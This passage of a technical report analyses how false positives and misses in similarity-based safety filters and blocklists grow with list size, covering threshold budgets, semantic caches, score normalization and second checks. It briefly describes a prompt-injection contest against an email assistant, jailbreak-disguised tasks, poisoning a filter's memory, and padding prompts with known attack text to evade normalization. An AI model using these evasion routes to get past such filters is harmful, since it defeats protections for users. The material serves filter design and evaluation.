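The operator also has to replace the queries as traffic changes, or the error rate can rise above the target. In *Semantic Caches for LLM Web Services Leave Their Error Budget Unspent*, Cui, Ma and Tang (2026) calibrated a semantic cache's threshold on the first tenth of a stream of queries, with a target of wrong answers on at most 1 percent of all queries, and then froze it. On a stream of 45,000 queries sorted by topic, the error rate ended at 11 to 13 percent.

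The frozen threshold stayed within its target on three shuffled streams even though the cache kept growing, so the change in topics probably did more harm than growth did. But growth is more dangerous for a blocklist than for a cache, because a new cache entry may correctly answer a later question, while a new blocklist item can only add false positives among harmless queries.

With a single threshold, a few hubs can also worsen detection for the whole list. Suppose one hub gives high scores to 0.2 percent of harmless queries. To meet a false positive target of 0.1 percent, the operator has to raise the threshold above many of those scores, which makes the filter miss more altered copies of every other item.

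### An error budget for each item

Per-item thresholds limit how many false positives a single item can cause. The operator divides the target false positive rate α into budgets α₁, α₂ and so on, which add up to at most α. The operator then sets each item i's threshold so that a harmless query matches the item with probability at most αᵢ. By the union bound, the false positive rate of the whole list is at most α, however much the items overlap. A hub, which is close to many harmless queries, gets a strict threshold, and the other items can keep looser ones. Stable Diffusion's filter has a threshold for each concept, but its developers set them by hand without such budgets.

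If the list will keep growing, the operator needs to save some of the budget for future items. A standard statistical method for this is alpha-spending, which *An exhaustive ADDIS principle for online FWER control* (2023) traces to Foster and Stine in 2008. The operator chooses a decreasing series of shares, γ₁, γ₂ and so on, that add up to 1, and gives item i a budget of αγᵢ. Adding an item then never changes an earlier threshold or breaks the overall limit. *Asymptotic Online FWER Control for Dependent Test Statistics* (2024) notes that the limit holds for any dependence between the tests.

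The cost falls on late items. Suppose the target is 0.1 percent, and the operator reserves half the budget for the first 1,000 items, a quarter for the next 9,000, an eighth for the next 90,000 and so on. With the normally distributed scores used earlier, where true matches average 7, the results are:

| Items | Share of budget | Budget per item | Threshold | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First 1,000 | 1/2 | 1 in 2 million | 4.89 | 1.8% |
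| 1,001 to 10,000 | 1/4 | 1 in 36 million | 5.43 | 5.8% |
| 10,001 to 100,000 | 1/8 | 1 in 720 million | 5.94 | 15% |
| 100,001 to 1 million | 1/16 | 1 in 14 billion | 6.42 | 28% |
| 1 million to 10 million | 1/32 | 1 in 288 billion | 6.86 | 44% |

With a million items, this plan misses 27 percent of true matches on average, compared with 16 percent for a single recalibrated threshold. A steeper series is much worse. If γᵢ is 1/(i(i + 1)), which also adds up to 1, the millionth item gets a budget of one in a million billion and misses 83 percent of its true matches. Detection is therefore weakest for the newest items, which may well be the attacks now in circulation.

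An operator who knows the maximum length of the list can instead give every item an equal share of the allowed false-positive rate. *Online Control of the Family-wise Error Rate (FWER) for Multi-stage Platform Trials* (2026) describes this choice for clinical trials that add treatments over time. For a blocklist, the drawback is that a threshold set for 10 million items misses 26 percent of true matches from the first day, while a threshold set for 1,000 items would miss only 1.2 percent.

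Some methods also recover unused budget. The best known is ADDIS-Spending, which Tian and Ramdas introduced in *Online control of the familywise error rate* (2019). It can skip a test with a clearly unremarkable result and reuse that test's budget later. But it needs extra assumptions about how the tests depend on one another, and near-duplicates on a blocklist could violate those assumptions.

Most filters don't need to reserve budget for future entries. A filter compares each new query with the whole list, so the operator can divide the budget again whenever the list grows. Researchers running a clinical trial can't do this, because they can't change the limit for a result they have already announced. A decreasing series of budget shares makes sense mainly when old thresholds are hard to update, such as when partner companies or users' phones hold copies of the list.

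The more serious problem is the amount of data needed. Splitting a total false-positive rate of 0.1 percent equally among a million items leaves each item a rate of one in a billion. Conformal calibration at that level takes about a billion harmless queries, compared with 999 for the single threshold. An operator with fewer queries has to extrapolate the tail of each item's distribution, with the risks described earlier, or group similar items and calibrate them together.

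### Per-item thresholds based on misses

*LLMail-Inject* (2025) describes a real prompt blocklist with per-item thresholds that could be set without harmless queries. The blocklist was used in a public contest where participants tried to trick an AI email assistant by hiding instructions in messages. For the second phase, the organizers blocked sentences from successful first-phase attacks and close paraphrases of them.

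The organizers asked GPT-4o mini to paraphrase each stored sentence and measured how far each paraphrase's embedding was from the original. Each sentence's threshold was the distance to its farthest paraphrase. If the model could not paraphrase a sentence, they used a threshold based on the distances for all the others.

In the general version, called a "Conformal Blocklist," the operator chooses a maximum miss rate and sets each threshold at the matching quantile of the paraphrase distances. The filter then misses a new paraphrase from the same model with at most that probability. This guarantee doesn't cover attackers who reword their prompts in some other way.

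Adding a sentence to the blocklist doesn't weaken the miss guarantees for the others, but nothing limits the false positives it adds. A sentence whose paraphrases vary widely gets a loose threshold, even if many harmless messages fall within it. An operator could combine the two approaches by using paraphrases to set the minimum looseness of each item's threshold and harmless queries to set the maximum. If the minimum exceeds the maximum, no threshold works for that item.

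### vCache: learning each item's threshold from use

vCache, a semantic cache by Schroeder and colleagues, learns a rule for each stored answer while the cache is running. For each entry, it records the similarity of earlier queries that matched it and whether the stored answer was right for them. It then fits a curve for the chance that the answer is right at a given similarity, and takes a pessimistic estimate from it to allow for the small number of records.

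Suppose the operator accepts wrong answers on 1 percent of queries. If the pessimistic estimate gives a new match a 10 percent chance of being wrong, vCache reuses the stored answer one time in ten and otherwise calls the chatbot. The chance of giving a wrong answer is then 10 percent of 10 percent, or 1 percent. Only the closest entry matters, so this limit applies to each query however many entries the cache holds. The limit holds only if the fitted curve has the right form and the queries are independent draws from an unchanging source.

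In practice, vCache makes few errors but also rarely reuses an answer. With a 1 percent error limit, Xin and Abouelseoud's own copy answered 1.2 percent of chat prompts and 0.8 percent of search queries from the cache, and gave wrong answers on 0.02 and 0.12 percent of requests, respectively. Cui and colleagues' copy reused answers more often, for 16 percent of chat prompts and 3.5 percent of search queries, but on the shuffled streams it made only 12 to 55 percent of the errors it was allowed. *Many Steps into One* (2026) reports reuse of 6 to 26 percent with error limits of 1 to 5 percent.

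The main reason is that an entry can't supply an answer until it has four labeled matches of its own. In Cui and colleagues' test, 33 to 64 percent of decisions involved entries with fewer than four. Xin and Abouelseoud explain that when a cache holds several versions of the same question, new versions match different entries, and few of those entries get enough labels.

Most blocklist items rarely match anything, so requiring reviewers to judge several matches before a new item can block attacks would be a serious flaw in a safety filter.

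The guarantee also depends on how accurate the labels are. vCache counts an answer as right if it agrees with what the chatbot would have said. In *Many Steps into One*, 62 to 92 percent of the reused answers were wrong, because the chatbot was often wrong. A filter that learned from reviewers' decisions would likewise repeat their mistakes.

Cui and colleagues designed a cache called Surplus to use more of the error budget. It shares labels among entries that paraphrase one another and applies one budget to the whole stream. It sorts possible matches into 48 levels of risk. Every 100 decisions, it estimates how many errors reuse at each level would cause, then allows reuse from the safest level upward until the budget runs out.

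To estimate its error rate, Surplus sends the chatbot a random share of the matches it would otherwise have reused. If it checks one in ten, each error it finds represents about nine that reached users. This estimate is unbiased even if the traffic changes. Surplus stayed within the error limit in all 15 combinations of stream and limit tested, while vCache exceeded it in one. On the shuffled streams, Surplus reused 40 percent more answers than vCache.

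A safety filter could share labels and budgets between related items in the same way, but a person would have to supply the labels by judging whether queries were harmful. A cache gets its labels automatically, because whenever it calls the chatbot, it can check the stored answer against the new one.

### Normalizing scores against a reference group

Another approach changes the scores instead of the thresholds. Speaker and face recognition systems often compare each score with those for a cohort, a set of reference samples known not to match. The two classic methods subtract an average and divide by a standard deviation, but they take these from different places:

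- **Z-norm** uses the stored item's scores against a cohort of harmless queries, which the operator can compute in advance. It corrects for hubs, whose scores are high against almost everything.
- **T-norm** uses the new query's scores against a cohort of reference items. It corrects for queries that resemble many items.

Suppose a security researcher's prompt and a recipe request each have a top similarity of 0.75 to a stored attack. The researcher's prompt has an average similarity of 0.55 to the reference items, and the recipe request has an average of 0.30, both with a standard deviation of 0.06. T-norm gives the researcher's prompt a score of 3.3 and the recipe request a score of 7.5. A threshold of 5 would then pass the researcher's prompt and block the recipe request, because 0.75 is much further above the recipe request's average.

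If the operator uses the blocklist itself as the cohort, a jailbreak prompt that resembles many stored jailbreaks will have a high average similarity to it and may get through. Attackers could exploit this by adding text from several known attacks. Harmless prompts written in a similar style make a safer cohort, but the operator has to collect them and keep them current.

A fixed cohort doesn't correct for the length of the list, because the highest normalized score still tends to rise as items are added. The false positive rate stays nearly flat only if the reference scores rise too. One way to make them rise is to compare a query's highest similarity with its next-highest. NEC's face recognition program, described earlier, also adjusts for the highest scores that occur by chance.

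The mathematics is simple if the comparisons are independent and chance scores have an exponential tail that falls in proportion to e^(−λs). The gap between the highest and second-highest chance scores then has the same distribution for any list length:

probability that the gap exceeds g = e^(−λg)

For a false positive rate of 0.1 percent, the required gap is ln(1,000)/λ. In the earlier example with an exponential tail, where each tenfold cut in false matches took 0.79, the required gap would be 2.37. The operator could keep that value while the list grew from a thousand items to a million. If the scores have a normal tail, the gaps shrink slowly as the list grows, so the same required gap would produce slightly fewer false positives.

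The filter still misses more altered copies as the blocklist grows, because the second-highest score rises and a copy has to score higher to stand out. Near-duplicates on the blocklist are a bigger problem. If the list holds five versions of one picture, a new copy may match all five almost equally well. The gap between the top two scores will then be close to zero, and the filter will let the picture through. The operator can avoid this by measuring the gap between the top score and the score of the closest item from a different group of near-duplicates.

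### Fitting the tail of each query's scores

A more elaborate version of this idea estimates the whole upper tail from the query's own scores. Scheirer and colleagues developed it for recognition systems under the name meta-recognition. For a filter, the steps are:

1. Compare the query with every stored item and set the highest score aside.
2. Take the next k highest scores, perhaps 100, as a sample of chance matches.
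3. Fit an extreme-value distribution to them, usually a Weibull.
4. Block the query only if its highest score would be very unlikely under the fitted distribution.

An exponential tail makes the calculation easy to follow. Suppose the 100 scores start at 0.60 and exceed it by 0.02 on average. The expected number of chance matches that score s or higher is then:

100 × e^(−(s − 0.60)/0.02)

A highest score of 0.80 gives 0.0045, which is above the limit of 0.001, so the query would pass. It would need a score of about 0.83 to be blocked. With a longer list, the 100 chance scores would start higher, so the required score would rise automatically. This is a version of BLAST's E-value that estimates the tail separately for each query.

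The method needs no harmless calibration queries, but it extrapolates a long way from a few scores. With 100 scores, the estimated average excess has a standard error of about 10 percent. If the true average were 0.022 instead of 0.020, the expected number of chance matches at 0.83 would be almost three times the limit. Near-duplicates are a problem here too, because extra versions of a true match end up in the sample of supposed chance matches and make the tail look heavier.

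The Extreme Value Machine, by Rudd and colleagues, fits a tail for each stored item instead of each query. *Toward Open-Set Face Recognition* (Günther, Cruz and colleagues, 2017) applied it to faces and described parts of it as an improved Z-norm. Z-norm assumes a normal distribution and uses the whole cohort, while the Extreme Value Machine uses only the samples closest to the stored item, which are the most likely to cause false matches.

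For each enrolled photograph, the software measured its distance to training photographs of other people, multiplied the distances by 0.7 and kept the 500 smallest. It fitted a Weibull distribution to these, with a shape κ and a scale λ. A new face at distance d then gets this score:

probability of belonging = e^(−(d/λ)^κ)

The score is 1 at a distance of zero and falls as the distance grows. It falls sooner for people with many lookalikes in the training data. The software compares the highest score with a single threshold, as an ordinary filter would.

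Günther and colleagues enrolled 602 people from a public collection of news photographs. They tested the software on other pictures of these people, mixed with pictures of two groups of strangers. The training data included one photograph of each of the 1,070 people in the first group and none of the 4,096 people in the second. They compared the Extreme Value Machine with a plain threshold on cosine similarity and with linear discriminant analysis, which learns to separate the people in the training data.

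When every face belonged to someone enrolled, the three methods did almost equally well, and the right person ranked first up to 96 percent of the time. With strangers included, the plain threshold lost much of its accuracy at low false positive rates. Discriminant analysis did well on the first group of strangers but much worse on the second. The Extreme Value Machine did well on both, but at a false positive rate of 1 percent it still identified only about 60 percent of the enrolled people.

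The study supports fitting a tail rather than using raw similarity, but it doesn't show how the method behaves as a list grows, because it tested only one list, of 602 people. It also had too few strangers to reliably measure false positive rates below 0.1 percent, and it left a comparison with Z-norm for later work.

Face recognition models have improved greatly since 2017, and that may matter more than the choice of scoring method. In *Watchlist Challenge*, Kasım, Boult and colleagues (2024) tested nine systems on surveillance-style pictures of students, with 1,000 people on the watchlist, and concluded that systems still need to get better at finding listed people while ignoring strangers. Most of the systems still compared faces by plain cosine similarity. Pangelinan and colleagues cite the Extreme Value Machine's advantage but warn that the best threshold on a raw score changes with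 the matcher and the conditions of use, so operators have to reset it for each deployment.

### Which error rate should the operator control?

All the methods above can be used to limit the chance that a harmless query gets blocked, which is the family-wise error rate for that query. Statisticians often control the false discovery rate instead, which is the expected share of flagged cases that are false, counted as zero when nothing is flagged.

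The usual method is the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure. To apply it to a day's traffic, the operator first gives each query a p-value, which measures how unusual its highest similarity is among n harmless calibration queries:

p-value = (1 + number of calibration queries that score at least as high)/(n + 1)

The operator sorts the day's m queries by p-value, finds the largest k for which the kth smallest p-value is at most kα/m, and flags the k queries with the smallest p-values. For example, flagging 20 of 10,000 queries with a false discovery rate of 10 percent requires p-values of at most 0.0002, so the operator needs at least 4,999 calibration queries.

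These p-values all depend on the same calibration set, so an unusual set shifts them all in the same direction (*Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, 2024). Bates and colleagues proved that the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure still keeps the average false discovery rate within its limit, but some other procedures exceed their error limits. Fisher's combination test, which checks whether a batch contains anything unusual, should raise a false alarm 5 percent of the time at its usual setting. When the batch is three times the size of a large calibration set, the false alarm rate is 20.5 percent.

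For a single harmless query compared with N stored items, the two error rates are equal, because every match is false. But Benjamini-Hochberg can catch attacks that Bonferroni misses. Bonferroni blocks the query only if its best match has a p-value of at most α/N. Benjamini-Hochberg also blocks it if the best two matches both have p-values of at most 2α/N, or the best three all have p-values of at most 3α/N, and so on. This could help catch a disguised attack that is moderately close to many stored variants. The limit on false positives holds if the comparisons are independent or have certain kinds of positive dependence, but the operator again has to estimate p-values far out in the tail.

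Controlling the false discovery rate across queries suits human review. Bates and colleagues give the example of a bank whose software flags unusual transactions for staff to check. If at most 10 percent of the flagged cases are false on average, staff spend most of their time on real ones. A content moderation team that ranks suspicious posts also benefits from limiting the share of false flags.

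Limiting the false discovery rate suits automatic blocking poorly, because an innocent user's risk of being blocked depends on how many other people are attacking. Suppose a platform receives 10,000 queries a day, 20 of them are attacks, and the filter catches them all. A false discovery rate of 10 percent allows about two harmless queries to be blocked, or 0.02 percent. If 2,000 of the queries are attacks, the same limit allows about 220 of the 8,000 harmless ones to be blocked, or almost 3 percent. A limit on the family-wise error rate gives a harmless query the same protection in both cases, as long as the harmless traffic doesn't change.

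## Can a cleaner list or a second check hold false positives down?

A cleaner list and a second check can each cut the false positive rate by a large factor, but the rate still grows from that lower level as the blocklist grows. If an operator removes half of the false positives, the blocklist can double before the rate returns to where it was. Some of these methods also open gaps that attackers can use.

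### Merging and compressing entries

Deleting an exact copy from the list changes nothing, because it matches the same queries as the original. Deleting a near-duplicate removes the few false positives that only that entry caused, but the filter also stops catching the altered copies that only it matched.

Merging helps most when the operator calculates the threshold from the number of entries. In the earlier example of 200,000 pictures stored in five versions each, merging the versions reduces N from a million to 200,000. With the normally distributed scores used earlier, the threshold can then fall from 6.00 to 5.73 and the miss rate from 16 to 10 percent. An operator who instead sets the threshold from each harmless query's highest score against the whole list gets most of this benefit without deleting any entries.

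Compression goes further by replacing each cluster of similar items with one representative. Zhang and colleagues grouped 16.4 million malware samples this way, mainly to save time. Their filter works under encryption, which hides the user's file from the server and the list from the user. Checking a 10-kilobyte file took 88 seconds against 1,000 representatives and 786 seconds against 10,000.

Compressing the blocklist can't reduce false positives unless the filter also detects fewer harmful images. Suppose the filter blocks images within 58 bits of a stored hash, and one representative hash replaces a group of hashes that lie up to 12 bits from it. The representative needs a threshold of 58 + 12, or 70 bits, to match everything the group matched. At that threshold, it matches every harmless image the group matched, plus others.

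In the ImageNet test described earlier, loosening PDQ's threshold by 12 bits made false matches about ten times as common. At that rate, one representative replacing five hashes would cause at least twice as many false positives as the five did separately. If the operator leaves the threshold at 58 bits, false positives fall, but some altered copies of the deleted items get through.

### Retiring items that cause false alarms

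An operator can often reduce false positives more by removing a few bad items. In the earlier example, 100 hubs in a list of a million items caused half of all false positives. Deleting them would halve the false positive rate while removing only 0.01 percent of the list.

Hubs are also easy to find. In a log of 10 million harmless queries, a hub that matches one query in 100,000 will match about 100 times. An ordinary item that matches one in a billion will almost certainly not match any, so the operator can use the log to find the worst items but not to confirm that the others are safe. If deleting a hub would let illegal material through, the operator can instead give it a stricter threshold or accept only exact matches.

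Drew, Zinar and colleagues (2026), in *ML-Powered LDAP Reconnaissance Detection using Weak Supervision*, describe a formal version of this screening at the security company CrowdStrike. Intruders in a company's network often search its directory of users and computers to plan their next move. CrowdStrike detects these searches with a list of stored patterns, called signatures. The signatures match exactly rather than by similarity, but each new one still adds a chance of a false alarm.

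Analysts had been adding about five signatures a year by hand. To find more, the researchers took 90 days of searches from 367 customers and labeled a search malicious if the same user had triggered a reliable security alert at about the same time. Machine-learning models then proposed candidate signatures, which had to pass two tests:

1. The signature had to match malicious searches significantly more often than their overall share would predict.
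2. For every relevant customer, the signature had to produce significantly fewer than one false positive a day. The researchers applied a Bonferroni correction for the number of customers and dropped the signature if even one customer failed the test.

Only 54 of 7,705 candidates survived. Analysts reviewed 81 live alerts from these signatures and judged 66 (81 percent) correct, close to the 84 percent measured on historical data.

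The correction accounts for the number of customers for each signature, but not for the number of signatures on the list. Each signature may cause almost one false positive a day, so the upper limit for a customer is almost 54 a day with 54 signatures and almost 540 with ten times as many. The few live alerts suggest that the real total was much lower, but the test doesn't guarantee that.

A limit on false positives for the whole list would take more data. A signature that caused no false positives in 90 days could still have a true rate as high as one every 30 days, at 95 percent confidence. Fifty-four such signatures could together produce almost two false positives a day.

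Drew and colleagues used the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which responds more to typical days than to the average, so it can also miss false alarms concentrated on a few days. A signature that raised no alarms on 81 days and 100 false alarms on each of the other nine would pass, although it averages ten a day.

### Exceptions that nobody removes

When harmless activity triggers a rule, analysts often keep the rule and add an exception for that activity. This preserves most of the rule's value, but the exceptions accumulate.

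In *The Exclusion Ratchet*, Dhananjeyan and Kumaran (2026) studied exceptions in SigmaHQ, a public collection of rules for spotting intrusions in computer logs. Across nine years and 8,234 revisions, maintainers added exceptions 1,642 times and withdrew them 304 times. An estimated 86.7 percent of exceptions lasted at least three years.

The paper suggests that people review a rule when it raises an alert, and an exception stops the alerts that would have prompted someone to reconsider it. Most of the removals came within a year. Maintainers didn't remove exceptions any sooner when a rule was the only protection against a particular technique than when other rules also covered it.

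One rule in the collection raises an alert when a program loads a Windows library for managing backup snapshots, as ransomware does just before it encrypts files. It gained 27 exceptions, and 24 are still in force. Maintainers replaced the other three with slightly different versions. In October 2022 the rule gained an exception for everything in the Program Files folders, with a comment that users should replace it with exceptions for the specific backup programs they run. The exception was still there three and a half years later.

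An exception creates a blind spot if an attacker can meet its conditions. For 64.1 percent of the exceptions based on file paths, an attacker could do this by giving a program the right filename, without administrator rights. Dhananjeyan and Kumaran studied a public collection, not a working security system, and didn't observe any attacks. Hand checks confirmed 83 percent of the new exceptions their software identified, but the imbalance between additions and removals is too large for the software's errors to explain.

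An exemption in a nearest-neighbor filter usually covers every prompt close to a known harmless one. Suppose a harmless lesson about phishing has a cosine similarity of 0.84 to a stored attack, and the operator exempts every prompt with a similarity of at least 0.90 to the lesson. The attack is 33 degrees from the lesson, and the exemption extends to 26 degrees. A prompt at the edge of the exemption could therefore be only 7 degrees from the attack, a similarity of 0.99, and still get through.

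The authors suggest giving each exception an expiry or review date and checking how broad it is before accepting it. A filter operator could also keep recording the matches that each exception suppresses and review a sample of them, which would restore the missing signal with little extra work.

### Storing harmless examples

An operator can store harmless examples as well as harmful ones instead of writing exceptions. The simplest version blocks a query only if the query is close enough to a harmful example and no harmless example is closer. Adding a harmless example can then prevent a false positive.

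Adding harmless examples does little about purely accidental matches. Suppose a filter stores a million harmful items, and the chance p that a harmless query accidentally matches any given item is one in a billion, for a false positive rate of 0.1 percent. The operator then adds a million harmless examples with the same p. A query that accidentally matches a harmful item will almost never also match a harmless one, so the rate stays at almost exactly 0.1 percent. The harmless examples help with hard negatives, such as a security researcher's questions, because those resemble other harmless questions.

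*Class-RAG* (Chen, Shen and colleagues, 2024) tested an early system of this kind at Meta that checks prompts to image generators. For each prompt, the software retrieves the two closest safe examples and the two closest unsafe ones. A language model trained for the task then reads all four with the prompt and decides whether the prompt is safe.

The system started with 7,050 examples and did poorly on I2P++, a collection unlike its training data. The researchers then added examples drawn partly from a separate portion of I2P++. They measured the area under the precision-recall curve, which summarizes precision over all possible thresholds and equals 1 for a perfect filter:

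| Examples added | Area under the curve, I2P++ |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.235 |
| 212 | 0.501 |
| 425 | 0.554 |
| 850 | 0.577 |
| 1,691 | 0.677 |

The filter clearly improved as the library grew, but this measure doesn't give the false positive rate at a fixed threshold, which could have risen while the area increased. The smaller sets were made by clustering the full set and keeping a central example from each cluster, so the table also shows the effect of compression. Halving the set of added examples this way lost almost a quarter of the improvement.

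Examples labeled safe influenced the model much less than examples labeled unsafe. When Chen and colleagues swapped all the labels in the library, the model changed its verdict to unsafe for 99.5 percent of safe prompts, but to safe for only 12.3 percent of unsafe prompts. They attribute this to the safety training of the underlying model, Llama 3. An operator may therefore need many more safe examples than unsafe ones to correct a bias toward blocking.

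### Membrane, a memory with two-sided entries

In *MEMBRANE*, by Choi, Yang and colleagues (2026), each entry describes one attack strategy, the conditions for blocking it and the similar requests that the filter should allow. For example, an entry about persuasion might block a prompt that uses a fictional story to ask for working weapon instructions but allow a request to brainstorm safety measures. The software writes each entry from a harmful prompt and a harmless counterpart.

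Membrane first retrieves up to 15 entries whose embeddings are similar to the prompt's. A language model then judges whether each entry applies, may apply or doesn't apply, and discards those that don't. In a second call, the model reads the prompt with the remaining entries and decides whether to block the prompt. If no entry clearly applies, the second call still includes some of the closest ones.

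The researchers tested Membrane on AgentHarm, a benchmark of tasks for AI agents, with 176 harmful tasks and 176 harmless counterparts. They disguised the harmful tasks with six jailbreak methods. Membrane refused 7 to 14 percent of the harmless tasks, depending on the method, compared with 28 to 53 percent for two other filters with adaptive memories. It missed 1 to 53 percent of the harmful tasks. GuardAgent, one of the other two filters, refused about half of the harmless tasks but missed far fewer of the harmful ones under several methods.

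Membrane's advantage did not hold in every test. On HarmBench, a benchmark of harmful requests to chatbots, a rival memory called RAD refused slightly fewer harmless prompts than Membrane under most methods, though it missed more attacks. In a repeat of the AgentHarm test with a larger model, Qwen3-32B, Membrane refused 35 to 48 percent of the harmless tasks.

Choi and colleagues also built the system up one part at a time. These are averages over the six jailbreak methods and the undisguised requests:

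| Version | HarmBench: harmless refused | HarmBench: attacks missed | AgentHarm: harmless refused | AgentHarm: attacks missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | 4.3% | 52.8% | 14.3% | 36.2% |
| Past prompts with verdicts | 1.9% | 42.4% | 12.7% | 30.3% |
| One-sided entries | 13.7% | 15.5% | 27.3% | 18.7% |
| Two-sided format, no harmless counterparts | 12.2% | 13.7% | 29.3% | 20.8% |
| Harmless counterparts added | 3.7% | 13.2% | 13.2% | 22.3% |
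| Relevance check added | 3.9% | 11.2% | 14.0% | 21.7% |

One-sided entries caught many more attacks but greatly increased false refusals. Adding the harmless counterparts brought false refusals back to about the level of a filter with no memory. The relevance check was meant to reduce the noise from irrelevant entries, but in this test it caught only a few more attacks and didn't reduce false refusals.

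The test of memory size used up to 80 pairs of harmful and harmless prompts on HarmBench and up to 32 on AgentHarm. The researchers reported an F1 score, which here combines the share of harmful prompts blocked with the share of harmless ones allowed. On HarmBench, the score rose by about 20 points with the first seven pairs and by 32.6 points with all 80. Like accuracy in the Latent Guard test, this score can rise even when false refusals increase.

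In a separate test, the memory learned from a stream of prompts that used an unfamiliar jailbreak method. False refusals rose in 11 of 12 streams. In the worst case, they rose from 5.1 to 17.0 percent while missed attacks fell from 73.9 to 34.5 percent. So even two-sided entries didn't stop false positives from rising as the memory learned. Membrane rejects near-duplicates and holds at most 200 entries, so its results are weak evidence about lists with thousands or millions of items.

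A memory that updates itself also needs protection from bad entries. When the researchers inserted entries crafted to provoke false refusals, at a rate of 20 percent, the refusal rate for harmless prompts rose from 10.8 to 32.1 percent. Giving unvetted entries a tenth of the normal weight in the search brought the refusal rate back to 10.8 percent.

### Requiring several matches

An operator can also wait for several matches from the same account before acting. Apple planned to do this in 2021 with a system to check photos stored in iCloud against a list of known child abuse images. Apple expected to require 30 matches before anyone reviewed an account, according to MacRumors' *Apple Outlines Security and Privacy of CSAM Detection System in New Document* (2021). Apple had postponed the system by early September and later abandoned it, according to the blog post *A (late) Layman’s Overview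 of the Technology Behind Apple’s CSAM Detection*.

Educated Guesswork's *More on Apple's Client-side CSAM Scanning* explains how Apple arrived at its threshold of 30 matches. Apple had measured three false matches in 100 million photos. To be cautious, it assumed a rate of one in a million and a photo library larger than any iCloud user's at the time. It then set the threshold to keep the chance of wrongly flagging an account below one in a trillion.

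If the false matches are independent, their number follows a Poisson distribution. For a library of M photos and a false match rate of f per photo, the average is λ = Mf, and the chance of at least 30 is:

P(30 or more) = 1 − Σ e^(−λ) λ^k / k!, summed over k from 0 to 29

This equals one in a trillion when λ is about 5.8. At the assumed rate of one in a million, requiring 30 matches is therefore enough for a library of about 5.8 million photos.

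Each photo faces the whole blocklist, so f is a list-level rate. If Apple had left its matching software unchanged while the list grew tenfold, f would have risen about tenfold as well:

| False matches per photo (f) | Largest library that meets the target with 30 matches | Matches needed for 5.8 million photos |
|---|---|---|
| 3 in 100 million (measured) | 190 million photos | 9 |
| 1 in a million (assumed) | 5.8 million photos | 30 |
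| 1 in 100,000 (ten times the assumed rate) | 580,000 photos | 120 |

At the highest rate, an account with 5.8 million photos would average 58 false matches and almost certainly be flagged. An account with a million photos would have about a one in 4 million chance of being flagged, which is far above the target. Before the tenfold increase, that chance was practically zero.

The measured false-positive rate could have risen 33-fold before it reached the one in a million that Apple had cautiously assumed. According to ITPro's *Apple shifts stance on CSAM scanning following widespread criticism*, Apple also said it might change the match threshold but would never set it below what the one-in-a-trillion target required.

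The weakest part of the calculation is its assumption that matches are independent. People take several pictures of the same scene, and if one accidentally matches, the others probably will too. Suppose every photo belongs to a burst of ten that match or fail to match together. Three matching bursts are then enough to reach 30. For a library of 5.8 million photos, with f still at one in a million, the chance of a false flag rises from one in a trillion to about 2 percent.

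Some accounts may also contain the kinds of pictures that the hash handles badly. Open Privacy's *ftpsi parameters*, a critique of Apple's numbers, points out that outsiders knew almost nothing about the test photos and that the hash might not work equally well on all images. The celebrity-face test described earlier supports this concern. At the estimated rate of 0.06 percent per photo for a list of a million faces, an account could exceed the target with fewer than 10,000 face photos.

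An operator can reduce the first problem by counting all matches from one burst, or all matches to one stored item, as a single match. A drawback of the whole approach is that an account with 29 listed images never comes up for review. The approach also suits reports about accounts better than filters for prompts, where a single successful attack may be enough to cause harm.

### The arithmetic of a second check

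Many filters send each match to a second check before they block anything. The final false positive rate is:

final rate = (rate at the first check) × (share of those false matches that the second check confirms)

If the second check makes its errors independently of the first, this share is its ordinary error rate. Two checks that each wrongly accept one harmless image in 1,000 as a match would together accept one in a million. In practice, the harmless images that reach the second check are those the first wrongly matched, and these are often hard for both checks.

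Suppose a platform receives 10 million harmless uploads a day and its first check has a p of one in a billion. The second check wrongly confirms 1 percent of ordinary harmless images but 20 percent of those that fooled the first:

| Stored items | Harmless uploads sent to the second check each day | Wrongly blocked if errors are independent | Wrongly blocked at the 20% rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 1,000 | 10 | 200 |
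| 1 million | 10,000 | 100 | 2,000 |
| 10 million | 99,500 | 995 | 19,900 |

The second check reduces false positives by the same factor in every row, so they still grow with the list. A developer who tests the second check on random harmless images would expect the figures in the third column but get those in the fourth. The test has to use images that have already passed the first check.

According to Educated Guesswork, Apple's system would have checked flagged images again with a different perceptual hash, and staff would then have looked at any that still matched. A second hash helps if it fails on different pictures from the first. Checks with similar designs or training data are less independent, which is also a risk when several face matchers have to agree. A human reviewer is more independent but may trust the software too readily.

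Reviewers' workload also grows with the list. If reviewing an image takes 30 seconds, the false matches in the table take about 8 hours of work a day with 100,000 items and about 830 hours with 10 million. If reviewers also receive 1,000 listed images a day, real matches make up half of their cases with the shortest list but only about 1 percent with the longest, which makes it harder to stay attentive.

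Software can do more of the checking, as verifiers do in semantic caches. Membrane makes two model calls for every prompt, however many entries it stores. But the relevance check examines only the closest entries, so it can't recover the right entry if a longer list has pushed it out of that group.

A second check can also reduce misses, because it lets the operator loosen the threshold of the first. In the earlier example with normal scores and a million items, a single check needs a threshold of 6.00 to limit false positives to 0.1 percent, and it misses 16 percent of true matches. With a threshold of 5.61, the first check flags about 1 percent of harmless queries and misses 8 percent of true matches. If a second check wrongly confirms a tenth of those harmless queries, the false positive rate falls to 0.1 percent. The two checks together then miss fewer true matches than the single check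 if the second misses less than about 8 percent of the true matches that reach it.

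## How should a filter be tested when its list will keep growing?

An operator should test a filter at several list sizes before launch and again after each batch of additions. A filter that passes a test with 10,000 items could wrongly block a hundred times as many harmless queries when the list reaches a million, or more if the new items resemble harmless content.

### A rate needs a list size and a threshold

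Comparing two filters' false positive rates is misleading if they were tested with lists of different sizes. Suppose one developer reports a rate of 0.02 percent with 1,000 stored items, and another reports 0.1 percent with 100,000. If false positives grow in proportion to the list, the first filter would wrongly block about 2 percent of harmless queries at 100,000 items, 20 times the second filter's rate. The threshold matters too, because either developer could get a low rate by requiring such a close match that the filter misses most attacks.

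*Biometric performance testing and reporting* (International Organization for Standardization [ISO], 2021) addresses this problem for biometrics. Anyone who reports an identification error rate under the standard must also state the number of stored records and the threshold. The test must include people who are not in the database, since only they can produce a false positive. The standard also discourages single-number summaries such as the area under an accuracy curve, which hide the threshold.

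The standard includes an optional measure called selectivity, which is the average number of stored records that a search for an unenrolled person wrongly matches. In a filter, this is Np. Dividing it by the false positive rate gives the average number of matches per wrongly blocked query, the measure of overlap described earlier.

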